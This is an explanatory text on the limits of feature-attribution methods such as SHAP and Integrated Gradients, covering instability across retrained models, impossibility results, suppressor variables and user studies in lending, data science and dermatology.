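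For tabular data, a simple version of the check needs no image generator. The analyst makes copies of the row with values changed by amounts within their measurement error, keeps the copies whose log-odds stay within, say, 0.1 of the original, and checks whether the same columns still score highest, with the same signs. If few copies stay within that range, the prediction itself is fragile, and the analyst should report that before any scores.

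### Models retrained on the same data

Training also involves chance, such as a network's random starting weights or the rows sampled for each tree, so two equally accurate models can use different columns. If two columns are exact copies, one model may use only the first and another only the second. Both models make the same predictions on real data, and interventional SHAP correctly ranks the two columns in opposite orders for the two models.

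In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated columns swapped places in the average SHAP ranking in more than 10 per cent of the retrainings. The count includes pairs of minor columns, so the most important column didn't necessarily change in all 52.

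They also prove that no ranking of correlated columns can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of columns in order, not that scores add up to a total. If two equally good models use a pair of columns in opposite order, a faithful ranking has to change with the model, so it isn't stable. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair tied, which makes it incomplete.

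Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the SHAP importances of many retrained models. Suppose that, over 25 models, income's importance exceeds the debt-to-income ratio's by an average of 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Their test divides 0.1 by 0.3/√25, which gives 1.67. This is below their threshold of 1.96, so the report should treat the two columns as tied.

Training more models would make the average more precise, but individual models would vary as much as before. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 37 per cent of individual models will still rank the debt ratio above income. The average describes what this kind of training tends to produce from these data, so an applicant rejected by one particular model needs that model's scores.

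Image models can be compared in the same way. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures how far the top 5, 10, 20 and 25 per cent of features overlap between retrained models whose performance lies within a set tolerance. (The Rashomon effect is the existence of many equally good models.) The paper treats low overlap as evidence that the models base their predictions on different features. Noise in the scores can also lower the overlap, so it helps that the paper uses both occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, which work very differently.

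Retraining doesn't always change the ranking. Lin and Fukuyama trained a decision tree, an XGBoost model and a neural network on simulated data with ten independent features, two of which had far stronger effects than the others. The models' accuracy ranged from 89 to 96 per cent, but the same two features had the highest average SHAP scores in all three. Large swaps in rank occur mostly when columns can stand in for one another. Giving such columns a single combined score often removes the swap, because the total for a pair is the same whichever copy the model relies on.

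### Why averaging methods or choosing the nicest map doesn't help

Averaging repeated runs of one method reduces noise, because every run estimates the same quantity. Different methods estimate different quantities, so their average can depend on the units of the inputs. In the linear example with f = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, the average of the gradient and gradient times input is 2 for the first column and 2.75 for the second. If the second column is measured in tens of euros instead of euros, its value becomes 1 and its weight becomes 5. The model and the applicant are the same, but the second column's average is now 5. Because the average changes with the unit, it doesn't measure how much a column mattered.

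Taking a majority vote among methods is no better, because the result depends on which methods are included. Han and colleagues found that LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave similar scores on continuous data, and that gradients and SmoothGrad gave scores similar to each other. A vote among these seven would usually go five to two because the first group is larger. This finding also makes the preferences in the COMPAS study look odd, because participants trusted Kernel SHAP and avoided gradient times input, two methods that often give similar scores.

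Picking the chart that looks right is especially risky when the model may be doing something wrong. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data. Someone who preferred the more reasonable-looking chart would have discarded that warning. The warning might have been false. To find out, one could change age and race in the model's input and see whether the prediction changes.

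### What agreement shows

If two methods remove features in different ways and still agree, the result probably doesn't depend on how the features are removed. Agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP on the same superpixels is weaker evidence, because both run the model on the same kind of altered picture and share any error this causes.

Developers can also train a model so that attribution methods agree more about it, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to control how much. This may be worthwhile if the resulting model is simpler, but it means that agreement alone doesn't show that the scores are right. Explanations can also be manipulated to hide what a model uses.

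Agreement between methods also does not show that the prediction is right. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared methods on artificial tables with known true scores and found that when the model made a mistake, all the methods explained its wrong answer. Even with the true scores available, the best method depended on the measure. On the linear task, LIME was best at finding the top columns, while the paper's own method was best at ranking all of them.

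Agreement between methods on one prediction is also weak evidence about other cases. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single local explanation reveals nothing about a model's decision function unless one knows that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. Repeating the explanation for similar inputs can provide that knowledge, but applying a second method to the same input doesn't.

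### When disagreement is useful

Sarpong and Commey hold that disagreement is informative only when the methods share the same settings. That is right for judging a method, but disagreement between methods that measure different things can reveal something about the model. If a column has a high Integrated Gradients score and a gradient near zero, the output has probably levelled off, as in the earlier example 1 − ReLU(1 − x). A small change in the column would then barely change the output, but returning the column to its baseline could change the output a lot.

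When Shapley values and removal scores differ, as they did when "good" changed sign in "not good", features interact or duplicate one another. When two columns keep swapping ranks across retrained models, the data don't determine which of them a model will use. In that case, a lender that gives "low income" as the main reason for a rejection may be giving a reason that depends on the random seed used in training, even if the scores describe its present model perfectly.

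## Deciding which conclusions the scores support

Even scores that describe a model perfectly may not support what a reader concludes from them. The safest conclusion is that a feature moved the output relative to a particular baseline. Readers often also infer which way the output would move if the feature changed, or that the model relies on the feature in general. Some conclude that the top-scored feature is the reason for the model's output, or that it matters in the real world. These further conclusions all need evidence beyond the scores.

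### From a score to the effect of a change

Suppose a model reads one feature, x, which takes each whole number from 0 to 10 equally often, and its output is

f(x) = −(x − 5)².

The output peaks at 0 when x = 5, drops to −25 at both ends and averages −10. At x = 6 the output is −1, so the SHAP value is +9. This score fully supports the safest conclusion, which is that the model's output is 9 higher at x = 6 than on average. To draw it, the reader only needs to know which output and baseline the score refers to, and that the program calculated the score accurately. Running the model at all eleven values of x would confirm it. When features interact, each feature's share also depends on the attribution method.

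A reader can't tell from a score of +9 whether raising x would raise or lower the output. The score is +9 at both x = 4 and x = 6, but raising x by 1 raises the output from −1 to 0 in the first case and lowers it from −1 to −4 in the second.

In a linear model, dividing the score by the feature's difference from its average gives the right slope. Here it gives +9 at x = 6 and −9 at x = 4, both with the wrong sign. The gradient is −2(x − 5), or −2 at x = 6, which correctly shows that a small increase lowers the output. The gradient can mislead about larger changes, as it did for f = x² earlier.

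### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

The parabola is a single counterexample, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that no way of reading the scores can be guaranteed to work for every model in a flexible class. They consider a user who sees the scores for one input and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves when one feature changes within a certain distance of its current value. For example, the output may rise throughout that interval as the feature increases, or fall throughout it.

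The user may follow any rule that turns the scores into an answer, including one that involves chance. Specificity is the rule's probability of a correct answer when the first description is true, and sensitivity is the same probability when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case, meaning the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that for every attribution method that is both complete and linear,

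specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary throughout the interval, and part of the baseline lies outside it. This usually holds when the baseline is a black image or a set of training data. Second, the class of possible models contains functions that behave as described inside the interval and follow straight lines outside it. Moderately sized neural networks can represent such functions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem for continuous features, but say the same argument works for features with more than a few distinct values.

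The proof works by changing the model far from the input. In a model that uses one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output minus the average output over the baseline. Raising or lowering the output elsewhere can therefore produce any score without changing the model's behaviour near the input. The table shows this for three models whose input x is a whole number from 0 to 10, with SHAP values at x = 6.

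| Behaviour near x = 6 | f(5) | f(6) | f(7) | Output at the other eight values | Average output | SHAP value at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | −1 | 0 | 1 | −11 | −8 | +8 |
| Falling | 1 | 0 | −1 | −11 | −8 | +8 |
| Rising | −1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 8 | −8 |

The first two models have the same output and the same score at x = 6, so no rule that uses only the output and score can identify which one is rising there. The first and third behave identically near 6 but have opposite scores. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because a feature that acts alone must get the score it would get in a model with no other features. The models in the proof have no interactions, so the problem remains even when interactions are ruled out. A dependence plot would help because it also shows the scores at other values of x.

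This theorem concerns guarantees over a whole class of models, including models that nobody would train, so it does not mean that SHAP gives the wrong direction half the time on real models. Nor does it mean that the scores are incorrect. In the table, +8 is exactly the difference between the output and its average. The theorem also does not cover methods that lack completeness or linearity, such as plain gradients and LIME.

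The theorem doesn't apply to gradients when the change to the input is small enough, because a gradient is the output's rate of change at that input and doesn't depend on the model's behavior elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a rule based on the gradient can then separate features that barely move the output from features that clearly move it, with a specificity and sensitivity of 1. How small the change must be depends on how sharply the model's output curves, which the gradient doesn't measure. SHAP and Integrated Gradients stay unreliable however small the change is, because their scores still depend on the baseline.

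Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the problem occurs outside the worst case. They consider models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Under certain conditions on the baseline, the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of these models. For example, suppose n is 2 and the baseline is equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8. If a = 1, the output at x = 1 is 0 and the average output over the baseline is 0.64, so the score is −0.64 although the slope is +1. Over all values of a, the signs disagree in about 31 per cent of cases. Someone who ignored the score and always guessed that the output falls as x increases would also be wrong in about 31 per cent of cases.

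### Are real models simpler than the worst case?

SHAP scores could still be a useful guide in practice, even without a guarantee, if trained models are smoother than the artificial ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, covering wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images. The researchers trained ten neural networks on each dataset with different random seeds, and computed scores for 20 test examples per network.

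To find out how each network actually behaved, they made 20 copies of an example and moved one feature up and down by as much as a tenth of its range. They then used the scores to judge whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it would, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They compared the signed score with a series of thresholds to judge direction, and the score's absolute value to judge sensitivity.

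SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all of these tests. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing, but also failed in many cases. On images, every method did close to what random guessing would achieve. The results were similar for test ranges from 1 per cent to 50 per cent of a feature's values.

The test of direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because SHAP would fail it even on a linear model. In the earlier lending example, each late payment adds 0.3 to the log-odds of default and the average applicant has one. An applicant with no late payments scores −0.3 and one with two scores +0.3, but another late payment would raise the risk for both. If values lie above and below the average equally often, the sign of the score alone predicts the direction only half the time. To predict it reliably, the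 reader also needs the applicant's own value, which can be used under the theorem but not under the experiment's rule.

This may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better in the experiments when the baseline was each feature's minimum rather than its average. No value lies below the minimum, so with that baseline the sign of the score in a linear model always matches the direction of the feature's effect.

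The results of the sensitivity test are harder to dismiss. In a linear model, columns with large weights tend to have large absolute scores, so SHAP should do better than guessing. Its poor results suggest that even small networks trained on ordinary tables are not simple enough for the reply to hold. The image results are weaker evidence, because Bilodeau and colleagues tested single pixels, and a small change to one pixel barely changes most networks' output. They also didn't test models built from decision trees, for which people often use SHAP. The reply may still hold for those models, and a model's owner can check directly whether it does.

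In an earlier paper, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, the team that proposed explanation cards examined how simple a model has to be (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025). They represent what a reader already knows as a class of functions that the model could be. Learning the prediction for one input narrows the class, and learning the explanation can narrow it further. They call the explanation informative if this last step reduces the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in a class can fit labels chosen by coin toss. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful to the model but uninformative, because it doesn't narrow the class any further.

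By this standard, whether scores are informative depends on what the reader already knows about the model. If the reader knows that the model is linear, its prediction and gradient at one input determine the whole model. If the model could be a linear function with tiny, steep ripples added, the gradient may reflect only a ripple. SHAP values are informative for decision trees with a known depth limit, provided the complexity measure uses enough data points. They are not informative for trees of unlimited depth, even if the model is known to be a sum of one-feature functions, when each of those functions can be a tree of unlimited depth.

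Readers can recover a deep tree's average output by subtracting the sum of the SHAP values from the prediction. Apart from that average, the SHAP values depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that share at least one value with the case being explained. A tree of unlimited depth can keep that average and those outputs fixed and still give any outputs on a finite set of cases that share no value with the explained case, by placing each one in a tiny region of its own.

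Günther and colleagues conclude that an explanation should come with a statement of how simple the model is or how much the explanation varies nearby. For the parabola, a developer could report the gradient of −2 at x = 6 and add that it changes by at most 2 for each unit of x. A reader could then work out that the gradient stays negative within 1 unit of 6, so the output falls as x rises from 5 (where the curve turns) to 7.

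Under this definition, an explanation is informative if it carries any information about the rest of the model, however little. SHAP values can therefore be informative but carry too little information to show the direction of a change. Values that are uninformative in this sense still account for the difference between one prediction and the average.

### Asking the model directly

The sure way to learn what a change would do is to make it and run the model again. For the parabola at x = 6, running the model at 5 and 7 settles the direction of a change of one unit. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs a guarantee takes when the user tries random changes. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, the user cares about changes of up to δ, and the output moves by at least ε somewhere in that range. After n random trials, the probability of detecting the movement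 is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each trial has a 40 per cent chance of success, so five trials detect the movement about 92 per cent of the time. If the output moves only at the edge of the range, the chance per trial is half as large. The number of runs needed grows quickly when features can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90 per cent, because a model could respond to only one rare combination of pixel values. Checking whether removing the whole watermark changes one prediction takes two runs.

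Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study by Liu and colleagues (2021) of the rules that decide which cancer patients may join a trial. Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how much a treatment improves survival. But a value of zero can also result from positive and negative effects that cancel. One can check the effect of dropping a rule by recalculating the hazard ratio with only that rule removed.

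### Whether the model relies on a feature in general

A large score for one applicant shows little about the next applicant. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* therefore advises users to aggregate the scores over an entire dataset if they want to understand a model's overall behaviour. Analysts often then discard the columns with the smallest average absolute SHAP values.

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can go wrong even when a column scores exactly 0 in every row. Their counterexample uses data arranged in a ring, but a smaller one works too. Suppose a hospital group has four scanners, of which 1 and 2 are at hospital A and 3 and 4 at hospital B, and all four are equally common in the data. A model reads the scanner and the hospital as two columns:

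| Scanner | Output with its real hospital | Output with the other hospital | SHAP value of scanner | SHAP value of hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | −3 | 0 | +1 |

On the real rows, the output depends entirely on the scanner, and the hospital column adds nothing. Yet in the SHAP values for those rows, the scanner always scores 0 and the effect is attributed entirely to the hospital. This is because interventional SHAP also runs the model on impossible rows, such as scanner 1 at hospital B, and the outputs there exactly offset the scanner's effect on the real ones.

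Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a neat cancellation, but someone who wants to hide a column could aim for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work by Slack and colleagues, who used the same dependence on unreal rows to make an unfair model look fair.

The remedy is to shuffle each column separately before calculating the scores, so that the average also covers the impossible rows. In the example, this raises the scanner's average absolute score from 0 to 1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a column with a small average after shuffling can safely be discarded, and that this also holds for Kernel SHAP, regardless of how well it approximates the exact values. But a large average doesn't show that the model needs the column. The hospital column's average is also 1 after shuffling, although the model's output on real rows would be the same without it.

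A direct test of a model's general reliance on a column is to swap the column's values between cases and measure how much the outputs or the error rate change. Swapping only between similar cases avoids impossible rows. Swapping scanners within each hospital changes the output from −1 to 1 or back. Swapping hospitals between cases from the same scanner changes nothing, because those cases all come from the same hospital. The test therefore correctly identifies scanner as the column the model relies on.

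### What a reason would add

A loan officer might explain a rejection by saying that the applicant's debts exceed half her income. This reason shows that debt and income counted as a ratio, and it gives a rule that others can apply to the next applicant. A chart with +0.8 for debt and +0.4 for income shows neither the ratio nor the rule. The bars would look the same if the model had penalised any debt above €20,000 and, separately, any income below €45,000.

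One score per feature is too few to show how the features combined. Günther and colleagues point out that with d features, SHAP combines 2ᵈ − 1 average outputs, which the reader doesn't know, into d scores. A chart of scores for ten columns therefore gives ten equations for 1,023 unknowns. Many different sets of averages fit the same chart, just as the words "dull" and "lifeless" had the same scores under three different rules.

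Testing the model can supply some of the information that the scores leave out. If the applicant owes €24,000 and earns €40,000, the lender can lower the debt in steps until the decision changes, which reveals any threshold. It can then double both the debt and the income, which keeps their ratio the same. An unchanged output would be evidence that the model uses the ratio, because two fixed thresholds would usually produce a change. The lender can also apply the supposed rule to other applicants and check how often it matches the model's decisions.

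An anchor, a type of explanation that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives such a rule from the start, such as "late payments of at least 3 and credit use above 80 per cent". Its coverage is the share of cases that the rule applies to, and its precision is the share of those that get the same decision as the original case. Günther and colleagues prove that an anchor with a precision of exactly 1 and positive coverage is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because it fixes the decision across a whole region. An anchor with a lower precision isn't informative for such trees, because the exceptions could be anywhere, including next to the applicant.

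The lender can only estimate the precision from a sample. If the model makes the same decision on all 300 randomly chosen cases that fit the rule, the true precision is probably at least 99 per cent. Even a rule that never fails describes only the model's behaviour, because two models can follow the same rule by different internal steps. Those steps don't matter to most applicants, as long as the rule predicts the decision.

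### Whether the feature matters in the world

A model can rely heavily on a feature that is unrelated to what it predicts. Suppose a factory wants to detect a fault in a machine from sound. The signal z is +1 if there is a fault and −1 if there isn't, and both are equally common. A microphone beside the machine picks up the signal plus traffic noise, x₁ = z + η, while a second microphone outside picks up only the traffic, x₂ = η. The best model subtracts one from the other:

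f = x₁ − x₂ = z + η − η = z.

This model is always right. If the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, the sign of x₁ alone would be right only about 63 per cent of the time. Traffic has nothing to do with the fault, so the outside microphone alone would do no better than guessing. Its reading, x₂, is a suppressor because it still improves the prediction when combined with x₁.

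When there is a fault and the noise is 3, the readings are x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, and their SHAP values are +4 and −3. The score of −3 supports every conclusion about the model's behaviour: x₂ lowered the output relative to the average, raising x₂ would lower the output further, and the model generally relies on it. But it would be wrong to conclude that traffic noise is evidence against a fault.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the general case, in which the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. The best linear weights are

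w₁ = α and w₂ = −αc s₁/s₂,

where c is the correlation, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise, and α is a scaling factor that gives the weights a combined length of 1. The suppressor's weight, which is also its gradient, is zero only if the correlation is zero or x₁ contains no noise.

Tests that remove features give it credit as well. With c = 0.8 and both standard deviations equal to 1, the formulas that Wilming and colleagues derive give these results:

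| Test | Rise in squared error for x₁ | Rise in squared error for the suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Set the feature's weight to zero | 1.12 | 0.39 |
| Shuffle the feature's values | 2.34 | 0.78 |

Because the scores are faithful, the reader can't detect this problem with a faithfulness test. The covariance between each feature and the model's output does distinguish the two features. In the factory example, it is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, since the output equals the signal and the traffic noise is independent of the signal.

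In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming and colleagues adopt a definition under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target, and they distinguish this from influence on the model's decision. The definition suits a scientist who wants to learn about machine faults, but it is too strict for an engineer who needs to know that the model will fail if someone unplugs the outside microphone. It also leaves out the information x₂ provides when combined with the first microphone's reading. When the first microphone reads 4, a reading of 3 on the second means a fault and a reading of 5 means none.

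A reader can't tell from a high score whether a feature is a suppressor or is confounded, meaning that it is associated with the target because some third thing influences both. Clark and colleagues note that the difference matters when fixing the model. Relying on a confounded feature can make the model fail in a new hospital where the association doesn't hold, while relying on a suppressor often makes it more accurate. If the factory's engineers mistook the outside microphone for a shortcut and removed it, the model's accuracy would fall from 100 to about 63 per cent.

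According to Google Cloud's documentation, neither a strong attribution nor the lack of one settles whether a feature is related to the target. Checking for an association between the two requires data but no attribution scores. Even a strong association doesn't show that the feature causes the target. A chest tube in an X-ray is associated with a collapsed lung because doctors insert tubes to treat the condition. A model that relies on the tube may therefore predict well, but removing the tube wouldn't cure the patient. A causal claim needs an experiment, or a study designed to rule out other explanations.

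### Are the scores worth computing?

Some critics argue that attribution adds little, since every conclusion beyond the first needs a direct test. Attribution can show only which features of particular inputs influenced the model, and a developer could learn as much by running the model on well-chosen test inputs and looking for features associated with its mistakes. Such tests also cover new kinds of inputs, for which scores on existing inputs are a poor guide.

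This criticism applies less to occlusion, because an occlusion score is the result of a direct test. When a model has only ten columns, testing each one takes so little computation that there is little reason to compute other scores first.

The case for attribution is stronger when there are too many features to test. A tester has to think of a watermark before testing for one, and may not do so until a heatmap highlights that corner of the picture. Plain gradients score every pixel with about as much compute as three runs of the model, while covering 256 patches one at a time takes 256 runs. When Ziegler and colleagues (2022) showed people which words influenced a language classifier most, the information helped them alter texts until the classifier made mistakes. But the work took a lot of human effort and explored only variations on existing texts.

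A quick list of features that may be causing a model's errors is useful only if it contains more of the real causes than a list made without the model. The watermark experiment shows how such a list can fail, because the networks' heatmaps marked the logo about as strongly whether or not it was informative. Suppose 5 of a model's 100 columns cause its errors. If the ten columns with the highest scores include four of those five, testing those ten is a good start, since ten random columns would include an average of only 0.5. If the top ten include no more of the five than a random draw would, computing the scores adds work without improving the search.

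In a fair comparison, two groups of developers would get the same model and the same number of test runs, but only one group would see the attribution scores. The measure would be the number of faults each group confirmed. Until the group with scores confirms more faults for a given kind of model, attribution scores for that kind of model are best treated as suggestions about where to test first.

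| Claim | Support from the scores | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| The feature moved the output against this baseline | Direct, if the method is complete; with interactions, each feature's share depends on the method | Compare the total with the model's outputs for the input and the baseline |
| Changing the feature would move the output in a known direction | Gradients show this for tiny changes; SHAP and Integrated Gradients only if the reader knows enough about the model's shape | Change the feature over the range of interest and run the model each time |
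| The model relies on the feature in general | A large average score is a reason to check; a small one justifies dropping the feature only if the columns were shuffled first | Exchange the feature's values between similar cases and measure the change in output or error |
| The feature is the model's reason | The scores suggest which features a rule might involve | Look for thresholds, change features together and apply the rule to new cases |
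| The feature matters in the world | None without further evidence | Check the association with the target in the data; for a cause, run an experiment or a causal study |

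## Giving scores to people who must act on them

Many people who receive attribution scores can't run further tests. A loan officer who gets a bar chart with an application, or a doctor who gets a heatmap with an X-ray, usually can't change the input and run the model again. To find out whether scores help, researchers have given people realistic tasks and compared their decisions with and without explanations.

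### Data scientists looking for errors

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Five had SHAP charts for a model built from many decision trees, and the other six had an additive model whose curves they could read directly. The researchers had planted the kinds of errors that data scientists meet at work. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10 per cent of the high earners with 38, the average, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

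Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems in the exercise, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. Ten of the 11 doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would still work, but the question was leading. They did much worse on the four problems hidden in the columns, with 11 detections out of a possible 44. Four noticed the false ages, three noticed that two columns both recorded education, three questioned the arbitrary ranges of working hours, and one noticed that a type of employer appeared under several names. Yet participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

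Some participants used the charts to rationalize the errors. One with the additive model saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared average ages, found that they matched the SHAP results, and reported the highest possible confidence. But the averages came from the same corrupted data as the model, so the match was not evidence that the ages were right.

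Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same data and models. About half saw the correct charts. The rest saw charts with the column names rearranged so that the least influential columns appeared to be the most important. People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident in the model, but they were about as confident in the explanations as the others, voiced suspicions no more often and rated the model just as ready for use. About two thirds of all participants gave the model high readiness ratings, mostly because of intuition and past experience with such models rather than a close reading of the charts.

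People who read the additive model's charts answered factual questions about them more accurately and with less mental effort than people who read the SHAP charts. They were also more sceptical of the model when the charts were scrambled. The two groups saw different models, but the models were almost equally accurate, so the result is a practical argument for additive models.

### Finding a shortcut without a warning

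*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied a fault in the model rather than errors planted in the data. The researchers asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. Some of the classifiers relied on a spurious feature that the researchers had planted in the training images. Only one of the two groups of participants received a warning about possible spurious features.

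Participants saw either SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influence function rankings, or only the model's predictions. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept the tester has defined, such as stripes. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
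|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without explanations or a warning, people recommended the faulty model as readily as the sound one. Heatmaps lowered the faulty model's median rating to 3, but that is a neutral answer, and a neutral reviewer won't stop a hospital from installing a model. Adding the warning to the heatmaps didn't lower the median further. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV tended to reject the faulty model, and TCAV can reveal a spurious feature only if someone has thought to define it as a concept.

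Measurements of the heatmaps may explain why the warning helped so little. Adebayo and colleagues added a text tag to dog photographs and compared the SmoothGrad maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The similarity (SSIM) was 0.76 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 for models that ignored it. Someone who knew about the tag would have seen it highlighted in both cases, much as in the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues. With plain gradients, the maps were closer to the ideal for models that ignored the tag (0.76) than for models that relied on it (0.71).

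When a developer already suspects that a model relies on a visible feature, Adebayo and colleagues recommend taking images that contain the feature and computing heatmaps for the class associated with it. Given the false alarms, the developer should also remove the feature and run the model again. The methods did worse on a blurred background than on the tag.

### Coloured words

Readers can also misjudge the score that a colour represents, even before they draw a conclusion from it. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff and colleagues (2022) showed crowd workers texts with importance scores and asked how important the words were to the model. The answers depended on the scores, but also on word length, sentence length, how many texts the person had already rated, and how the word's score compared with others in the sentence.

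*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) repeated the test with Wikipedia texts and SHAP values instead of the earlier study's restaurant reviews and Integrated Gradients. Word length and repeated exposure again affected the ratings, as did capital letters and a word's grammatical role. The same effects appeared when the scores were random numbers. Random scores are unrelated to word length, so the distortion must come from the reader rather than from long words being more important to the model.

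A coloured background behind "disappointing" covers about four times as much of the line as one behind "bad", even if both words have the same score. Schuff and colleagues developed two corrections that compensated for the effects of word length and repeated exposure. Printing the number under each word is simpler, though the colour may still sway readers. The study's participants were lay people, and the distortions varied between displays, languages and tasks, so a company that shows coloured text to lawyers or doctors would need to test it with those readers.

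### Doctors and lay people judging skin images

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether explanations lead to better decisions. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2026, but the figures here come from the preprint. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs each, with and without a model's prediction. The model classified ten of each person's photographs correctly and two incorrectly.

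All participants saw the prediction and the model's confidence. Three of the four groups also got an explanation, either a Grad-CAM heatmap, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a text written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent. The table shows the change in percentage points for each group.

| Explanation added to the prediction | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
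|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language-model text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The heatmap made almost no difference. Compared with the prediction alone, it added 0.9 points when the model was right and subtracted 0.7 when it was wrong. The language-model text had much larger effects, adding 4.8 points when the model was right and subtracting 6.5 when it was wrong. The text made people follow the model more often without helping them recognise its mistakes. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, although the extra loss from the text when the model was wrong was statistically significant.

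The overall gains depend on the model being right 83 per cent of the time. If people reacted the same way to a model that was right 60 per cent of the time, accuracy in the heatmap group would change by 0.6 × 9.5 − 0.4 × 15.3 = −0.4 points, slightly worse than without help.

In a second experiment, 153 primary-care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 cases. Without the model, their first choice was right in 11.5 per cent of cases on the four main conditions. The model raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average, with a gain of about 26 points from the prediction alone and 17.7 with the language-model text. The difference between the prediction-only and language-model groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), although the averages match Zewe's report, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians did best without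 an explanation. Heatmaps slightly raised the physicians' confidence.

Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise. Another reason is that their accuracy started at only 11.5 per cent, so it could not fall far, whereas the lay people's started near 70 per cent. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence for expertise, because the students relied more on the model than the physicians did on the same task.

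Xu and colleagues also found that lay people who deferred to the model had been less accurate without it than other lay people (65.8 per cent against 72.5 per cent). They infer that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. But they counted people as deferring if they misjudged every photograph that the model misjudged, and each lay person saw only two of these. Someone who is right half the time would get both wrong a quarter of the time without following the model.

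Some participants saw the prediction before making their own diagnosis and others saw it afterwards. Final accuracy was about the same, but those who saw the prediction first deferred to it more often. Among physicians given language-model text, deference rose by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's. This takes little effort and leaves a record of what the doctor thought before seeing a heatmap.

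### When explanations helped

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found that explanations of a model's predictions made dermatologists slightly more accurate on average. The average of their success rates on melanomas and on harmless moles was 79.9 per cent when they saw only the predictions and 82.7 per cent when they also saw explanations. The gain was statistically significant, but only 34 of the 76 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

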